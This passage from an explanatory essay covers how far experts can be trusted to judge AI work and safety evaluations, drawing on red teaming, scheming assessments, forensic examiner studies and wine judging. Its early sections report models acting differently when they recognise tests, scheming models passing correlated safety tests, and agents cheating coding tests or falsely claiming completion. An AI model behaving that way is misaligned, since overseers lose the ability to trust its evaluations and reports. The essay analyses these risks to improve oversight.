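| The system hides its failures in the 43% of trials that it recognises as tests | 1.7% |
| The same, and reviewers notice a third of the remaining failures | 5.2% |

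Physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, so it is realistic to assume that some experts notice a third of failures. Repetition can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. If a system responds the same way to every version of a situation, 300 conversations covering 30 situations amount to only 30 trials.

The 43% comes from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). It is the share of transcripts in which an AI judge concluded, from readings of the model's internal state, that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model behave. The table assumes the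 worst, that the model behaved well in all those trials only because it recognised a test. The true effect could be much smaller.

These calculations don't apply to attacks that red-teamers choose by hand. Suppose 1% of real requests concern one subject, and the model fails on all of them. Reviewers who drew 300 real requests at random would miss the problem only about 5% of the time. A team that wrote 300 attacks on other subjects would miss it every time, however skilled they were.

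If 30 of a red team's 300 attacks succeed, that also does not mean that 10% of ordinary users will get a harmful answer, because the team was trying to get one. The share of ordinary requests that produce harmful answers is likewise a poor measure of how often deliberate misuse will succeed, because malicious users look for failures.

Red teams are still useful because random sampling finds rare failures very slowly, while an expert who knows where to look may find one in an afternoon. When a strong team finds nothing, the developer has some reason to be reassured, but can't say how much without knowing how often that team finds weaknesses that are there.

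### From many results to one decision

Someone has to combine all these results to decide on release. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could go badly wrong as AI agents take over safety research, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which developers use each generation of agents to study the next. The aim is an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

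Developers cannot directly measure whether a powerful model would do serious harm, because the decisive test would be to put it where it could do so and see what it did. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the model they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call this assessment a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

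Flawed judgement is common in science, but later experiments often correct it. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium thought to carry light waves, after experiments failed to find it and Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. In safety research, the correction might come only after a developer has released a dangerous model. This is a more serious version of the problem Kahneman and Klein identified, in which experts lack rapid and clear feedback.

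The errors could be in individual studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI agents' research to be harder to find than those in human research. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. Some of the agents' arguments may be too hard for people to follow, and agents can produce far more work than anyone has time to read carefully.

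An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could fail.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming would pass each paper's test, and a scheming model would pass half the time. If the papers are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%.

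Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change that 9%, but one equally strong paper that did not depend on the theory would cut it to about 5%. A reviewer should therefore care less about the number of favourable studies than about how many ways they could all be wrong at once.

Bowkis and colleagues argue convincingly that this could happen, but they do not measure how often it does. They cite cases of current models misreporting or cheating. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Because people caught these failures, the cases are better evidence that agents produce misleading work than that reviewers would accept it. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present.

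AI agents can also do good safety research when a benchmark can measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to reduce ten measurable problems, including deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted. This is encouraging, but it doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues' argument, because somebody still has to judge whether a better score on a deception benchmark means that a more powerful model would be honest.

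### How far safety researchers agree about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on whether one safety research proposal is better than another, a judgement that has no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their answers.

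The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not make researchers agree more with outsiders overall. Only the preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion were clearly better than chance, and these made up less than a fifth of the total. Even the rise from 59% to 68% could be luck, since it is based on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

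These results do not show that the researchers were overconfident. "Strong" is not a probability, so nobody can compare it with a success rate, and the researchers mostly did not claim to be sure. Their confidence after discussion was useful, because other people were more likely to agree with the judgements the researchers were more confident in.

To build their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Many pairs combined proposals for different questions, and often no single outside researcher had scored both, so they picked a score for each proposal at random from the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the original preference 77% of the time.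 On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

The 77% is therefore an estimate of how often experts agree when one of them sees a clear difference. It is much too high for an ordinary pair of proposals. Baig and colleagues also call it the researchers' "accuracy", but nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. When Si and colleagues did have people carry out research ideas, the scores given before the experiments poorly predicted the scores given afterwards.

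The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that.

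The comparison also favours the humans, because only they discussed the proposals with each other. In an exchange about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

More time would probably resolve some of their disagreements. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and found that in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time might not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

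### Whether checking is easier than doing

Much of the hope for automated safety research depends on people being able to recognise good work they could not have produced. Safety researchers disagree about how far people can do this.

The optimists point out that people often delegate work they can't do themselves. Anybody can check that a smartphone makes calls and plays music, even though no one person could design every part of it. Most people could see that astronauts had reached the Moon and returned without being able to land a spacecraft there themselves. A client who can specify a result and test for it does not need to understand how the experts achieved it.

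Sceptics reply that these are finished products with obvious tests. A small business owner who hires someone to write a customer database may notice that it is slow and full of bugs, but he can't tell in advance whether a programmer is good, and he may not know how much better the software could have been. On this view, delegation succeeds mainly when the product is standardised or the person in charge could have done the work. Safety research is neither standardised nor easy to test, and a bad proposal can look very convincing.

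Some sceptics also argue that, of all the possible ten-page proposals that would impress a reviewer, only a tiny share would work, because being right is much harder than just looking right. They conclude that a process that searches only for impressive proposals will mostly find bad ones.

This argument seems to prove too much, because it applies equally to proposals by people. Its conclusion is the same however skilled the reviewer is, though skill should matter a great deal. It also assumes that authors pick at random from everything that looks good. Sceptics answer that a human author can examine the reasoning behind her own proposal and explain it to others, while an AI's real reasoning may be very different from the explanation it gives.

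The two sides disagree less about short reviews. Even some optimists accept that fooling a reviewer who has little time is easier than doing good work, but they expect the reverse when reviewers have longer and well-informed critics can point out flaws. *TASTE* tested the case where both sides expect trouble, so its results can't settle the dispute. A better test would give reviewers weeks and expert critics, then compare their verdicts with results they had not seen.

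Reviewers also don't need to recognise every good proposal. If AI agents can write proposals with little effort, people can reject most of the good ones as long as they almost never accept a bad one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are good. A lenient reviewer who accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones will approve 90 good proposals and 495 bad ones. A strict reviewer who accepts 10% of the good ones and 0.01% of the bad ones will approve 10 good proposals and about one bad one.

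It is unclear whether anyone could be that strict reviewer. She would have to reject 9,999 out of 10,000 bad proposals, and training the agents to win her approval would make bad proposals harder to reject. Some optimists doubt that people could do this alone and hope AI critics will find the flaws for them. Such critics would help most if they noticed different things from the agents that wrote the proposals, which is far from certain if both came from the same model.

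## How to test expert judges before relying on them

An organisation can measure an expert judge's accuracy by mixing items with known answers into her ordinary work. You can't tell from her credentials whether she would reject 9,999 out of 10,000 bad proposals.

### A test inside ordinary work

Suppose an expert judge will review 400 documents for serious errors. The organisers plant errors in 20 documents and check another 20 very carefully, so 40 of the documents have known answers. Another 40 are repeats of documents she has already seen, with dozens of others in between. The remaining 320 are ordinary work.

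The organisers remove anything that would reveal which documents are tests, or whether a person or a model wrote them. For each document, the judge records a verdict and her confidence in it, from 50% to 100%, before she talks to any colleagues. She may answer "cannot tell", but she still records which way she leans. Planting only 20 errors keeps flawed documents fairly rare, as they are in most real work.

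Judges' expectations can ruin a test. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 test by Collaborative Testing Services, a company that tests forensic examiners. The company asked 280 firearms examiners whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun. None did, but 19% of the answers on the three difficult bullets were false matches. Some examiners had assumed that there must be a match. One gave a definite answer because he wrongly believed that his laboratory no longer allowed "inconclusive". Organisers should therefore tell judges that there may be no flawed items and that they can answer "cannot tell".

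Error rates on one company's firearms tests are usually 1% or less, but its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. A test that nearly everyone passes can identify incompetent judges but not good ones.

Hidden tests can also find faults outside the judge. CSAFE (2025), a forensic science centre based at Iowa State University, reports on such tests in a fingerprint laboratory, where examiners used software to search a database for matching prints. The examiners made no false matches, but they found no match for 41% of the test prints even though the right finger was in the database. In all but two of those cases, the software had not offered them the correct print, so better examiners would have missed it too.

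### Scoring one judge

Suppose the judge is right on 30 of the 40 items with known answers, or 75%. The Wilson formula gives a range for her true accuracy:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share she got right, *n* is the number of items, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 60% to 86%. If her average confidence was 90%, which is above the whole interval, she was probably overconfident on this kind of test. A judge whose true accuracy was 90% would get 30 or fewer items right in only about one in 200 tests.

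Her test result doesn't show that she is overconfident in her ordinary work, because half of the test items were flawed. Suppose she caught 12 of the 20 planted errors and wrongly flagged two of the 20 sound documents. If 5% of ordinary documents are flawed, she would be right about 88.5% of the time, and an average confidence of 90% would closely match her accuracy. But only 24% of her flags would be right. If she were also 90% sure of her flags, she would be badly overconfident about the verdicts that matter most to the people she accuses. The organisers should therefore compare confidence with accuracy separately for flags and approvals.

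The repeated documents measure her reliability. Suppose she gives the same verdict both times on 32 of the 40, or 80%. She flags only about 12.5% of ordinary documents, and two random sets of flags at that rate would match 78% of the time, so her kappa is only about 0.09.

The repeats also give an upper limit on her accuracy, even though nobody knows the right answers. She changed her verdict eight times, and each time at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. At least eight of her 80 verdicts are therefore wrong, so her accuracy on these documents can't be above 90%.

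Forty known answers are too few for several other purposes. Her true catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, although she scored 60%, and her true false positive rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, although she scored 10%. A colleague who scored 34 out of 40 might be no better than she is. If she used five levels of confidence equally often, each level would have only eight answers. A judge who is right 90% of the time would get at least two of eight wrong about 19% of the time. Measuring her overall accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 290 items. To show that she accepts fewer than one bad proposal in 10,000, the organisers would have to test her on about 30,000 bad proposals, and she would have to reject every one.

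### A Czech experiment on feedback

Testing can also improve judges if they are told the correct answers. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* with 255 native Czech speakers, whose average age was 24. They had GPT-4o continue human texts in many genres, from fiction to blogs, and paired about 100 words of each AI continuation with about 100 words of the real one.

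Each participant saw 17 pairs of texts, chosen at random from 672, and three more pairs that checked whether they were paying attention. They said which text was easier to read and which one a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One randomly assigned group found out after each pair whether they were right, and the other saw only their overall result at the end.

| | Immediate feedback | No feedback until the end |
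|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| 95% interval | 62.2% to 67.7% | 52.0% to 58.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.19 | 4.30 |

Participants' odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% with each pair when they got feedback, but did not improve without it. The 65.1% includes the early pairs, before participants had learned much, so it probably understates how well they did by the end.

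Average confidence was about the same in both groups, but the most confident answers were much more accurate with feedback. Without it, people who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. However, after accounting for differences between participants and texts, Milička and colleagues found no statistically significant link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback reduces misplaced confidence than that it makes confidence a reliable sign of accuracy.

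Feedback seems to have worked by correcting a mistaken belief. Participants found the AI text easier to read about 70% of the time, but tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Those who got feedback relied on this assumption less. A few people who got no feedback were wrong on most pairs, probably because they kept using a bad rule that nobody corrected.

People who used AI more often did no better in either group. The five frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study did succeed, but they used models specifically for writing and editing, while the Czech survey asked about any use.

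The participants were mostly students and graduates rather than expert judges, and they always compared two texts. The researchers also didn't test them again later or on another model, so the benefit may not last or carry over to other models. But experts may need feedback just as much. In an earlier study that Milička and colleagues cite, both new and experienced teachers were overconfident about identifying AI-written student essays.

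### Fingerprint and handwriting examiners

Forensic scientists have run much larger tests with known answers. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) covers 14,224 responses from 156 fingerprint examiners. Each examiner was assigned 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 pairs from different people. Examiners did not know these proportions and could not skip pairs (To and Cuellar, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 2026).

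Examiners wrongly matched 0.2% of print pairs from different people, and one examiner made most of these errors. The examiners correctly ruled out a match for 69.8% of these pairs, called 12.9% inconclusive and judged 17.2% too poor to use. They wrongly ruled out 4.2% of the true matches.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) tested 86 working examiners on up to 100 comparisons each over about ten months. For each comparison, examiners could say that the same person had definitely or probably written both samples, that the same person had definitely or probably not written both, or that they could not reach a conclusion. When different people had written the samples, examiners said 3.1% of the time that the same person had definitely written both. Eight examiners made more than half of these errors.

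Examiners' performance was linked to their training but had no clear link to their experience. Those with less than two years of formal training gave definite answers more often, so they were both right and wrong more often. When they declared a definite match, they were right 89.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the better trained examiners.

The researchers asked examiners how difficult each comparison was, but not how confident they were. Examiners rated most of their false matches as easy or very easy. The worst case was a pair of samples by twins, which led to 23 false matches. Examiners called 19 of those comparisons easy or very easy and none difficult, so a laboratory that rechecked only comparisons rated difficult would have missed all 23.

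Ten comparisons appeared twice. Examiners repeated their exact conclusion 68% of the time and came within one step of it 92% of the time. They reversed a definite conclusion only 1% of the time, so they were inconsistent mainly about how strongly to state their conclusions.

All these error rates depend on how researchers treat inconclusive answers. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated the rates for a 2011 fingerprint study and a more recent bullet study. The table combines their figures with the same calculation for the other two studies. It excludes prints and bullets that examiners considered unusable.

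| False positive rate | Inconclusive counts as correct | Inconclusive left out | Inconclusive counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fingerprints, 2025 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Handwriting | 3.1% | 3.6% | 18% |
| Bullets | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58% |

The row for bullets covers only examiners who were willing to rule out a match from fine marks on the metal. Others never did so, possibly because their laboratories forbade it.

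In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) argued that the handwriting study should exclude inconclusive answers and count wrong "probably" answers as errors, because jurors treat "probably" much like a definite match. He calculated an error rate of 8.2%, which Hicklin and colleagues corrected to 9.3% in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022). They objected to treating this as the only error rate, since examiners use "probably" to express weaker evidence. Both calculations are legitimate, because a juror needs to know how often an examiner's testimony points to the wrong person, while a laboratory also needs to know how strongly the examiner stated that conclusion.

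Luby and Kadane suggest a compromise. If two examiners call everything inconclusive and their colleagues call nothing inconclusive, the examiners are the likely cause. If everyone calls the same item inconclusive, the item is. They therefore blame examiners for only part of the inconclusive answers:

examiners' share = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

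In the 2011 study, this share is 15.5% for prints from different people. Counting that share of the inconclusive answers as errors would give a false positive rate of roughly 3%. For the bullets, the share is 74% and the rate would be about 43%. But if a whole profession gave up too easily on the same items, this method would not count those inconclusive answers as errors.

If a test ignores inconclusive answers, a judge can avoid every error by never giving a verdict. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes a test of whether people could tell genuine from disguised handwriting. Professionals were right 73% of the time and inconclusive 23%, while novices were right 80% of the time and inconclusive 8%. The professionals made fewer errors, but novices might have done the same if the researchers had told them to answer only when very sure.

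Scurich and Albright recommend collecting a confidence rating for every judgement, which would show whether the professionals could see more or were just more cautious. People who test judges of AI work should do the same, and should report right, wrong and "cannot tell" answers separately. A "cannot tell" answer has different consequences in different jobs, because a teacher who gives it has not accused a student of using AI, while a safety reviewer who gives it has not cleared a model for release.

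### Accrediting wine judges

Wine competitions could choose their judges by serving them some wines more than once without telling them. In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) proposed that an expert should reach a weighted kappa of 0.7 on the repeated wines. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so a Silver followed by a Gold lowers a judge's score less than no award followed by a Gold. In both his own study and the Australian one, fewer than 30% of the judges would have qualified.

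Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, developed a more flexible test. A judge passes by giving similar awards to several glasses of the same wine, and the organisers decide how many neighbouring awards count as similar. Hodgson and Cao calculated how likely a judge would be to pass each version by luck. For example, a judge who picked at random from four possible awards would give three glasses of one wine the same award or two neighbouring ones 34% of the time. She would do this for four wines in a row only 1.4% of the time, so a competition using this rule would need to repeat several wines.

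Few judges at a major wine competition passed Hodgson and Cao's test, and many who failed had long careers in the industry. Judges looked more consistent by the more lenient measure in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), which examined four tastings. About a third came within one rank of perfect consistency and two thirds within two, which was better than chance.

Accreditation may also not last. In InDaily's *Wine judging is not a science* (2013), Hodgson said that judges who were consistent one year "were ordinary the next year". Some of them had probably been lucky the first year. Reliability may not carry over between wines either. In *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine*, tasters who were reliable on three hidden glasses of one Sauvignon Blanc tended to be reliable on other Sauvignon Blancs, but the link was very weak for Pinotage.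 A competition would therefore have to test judges regularly on each kind of wine they judge, and the test would still measure only their consistency, not their accuracy.

### Records, watermarks and second readings

A judge who does poorly on such a test may still be useful alongside other evidence.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and edit histories | That a work developed in stages, and when | People can fake drafts or retype AI text, and honest authors may have kept none |
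| Signed record of a file's origin | Which device or program signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Websites may remove the record, and a camera will sign a photograph of an AI image |
| Watermark | That a particular company's model probably produced the work | Editing weakens it, and many models add none |
| Second reading | That two judges reached the same verdict separately | Both may make the same mistake |

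Drafts were the main evidence that cleared the winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and an author's memory is a poor substitute for them. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which of their ideas and texts they had produced with AI. Their confidence only modestly predicted whether they remembered correctly, and it predicted this least well when they had used AI either to think of an idea or to write it up, but not both. An honest author could therefore give a wrong account of how they wrote something and feel sure of it.

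To make a signed record, a camera or editing program calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and even a small change to the file will make the check fail. Most files have no signed record, so a file without one could have come from anywhere.

One kind of text watermark secretly divides the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the model favour one half. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 would come from the favoured halves by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven. A marked text might have 140, and chance would produce at least that many less than once in ten million texts. If someone rewrote half of the words, the count would fall to about 120, and chance would produce at least that many about once in 350 texts. If the judges of a prize with 7,806 human-written entries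 treated a count of 120 or more as proof of AI, they would wrongly accuse more than 20 writers.

A second reading helps most if the two readers make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree 62.5% of the time and be right in 90% of those cases. But if half of each reader's mistakes are on items that fool them both, they will agree 79% of the time and be right in only 82% of those cases. Testing both readers on items with known answers can reveal the overlap. Out of 40 such items, both would be wrong on two or three in the first case and about six in the second.

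The forensic studies suggest that a second person can catch many errors. In the handwriting study, another examiner repeated a false definite match 7.9% of the time. In the 2025 fingerprint study, second examiners repeated none of the false matches, but they did repeat 15% of the decisions that wrongly ruled out a match. Those examiners worked separately. In a European study of firearms casework that Scurich and Albright cite, the odds of a second examiner disagreeing were five times higher when that examiner did not know the first one's conclusion.

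An AI system can also be the second reader. It may detect different things than a person would, as the AI reviewers of scientific papers did, but it needs the same test with known answers.

### Costs, new models and missing answers

The 80 test items in the example take up a fifth of the judge's time. They take more than 13 hours at ten minutes each, or 80 hours for professional work that takes an hour to assess. Somebody also has to plant the errors and verify the sound documents. Feedback adds to this work, because the organisers can't retest a judge on an item once she has seen the answer.

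Organisations can spread out the testing by adding a few test items each week and combining the results. But by the time they have 290 answers, the judge may be reviewing work by a different model. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found text from GPT-3 harder to detect than text from GPT-2. One of the frequent users in Russell's study also did far worse when the team switched models. Each round should therefore include work from the newest models, and the organisers should report those scores separately, even if there are few of them.

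When no items with known answers are available, organisers can still test a judge by repeating items. If she often contradicts herself, she must often be wrong. They can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as an author's name, and see whether her verdict changes. They can compare her verdicts with those of colleagues who judge separately, although agreement is weaker evidence. In the handwriting study, a conclusion chosen by more than half of the examiners was never wrong. But often no conclusion had a majority, and for the pair of twins the examiners judged worst, the most common answer was that one person had probably written both samples.

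For safety reviews, a developer can sometimes test a red team by building a weakness into a test model and seeing whether the team finds it, though this measures only how well the team finds that kind of weakness. For research proposals, reviewers can write down what they expect each experiment to find and how sure they are. Their predictions can then be compared with the results of the experiments that are carried out.
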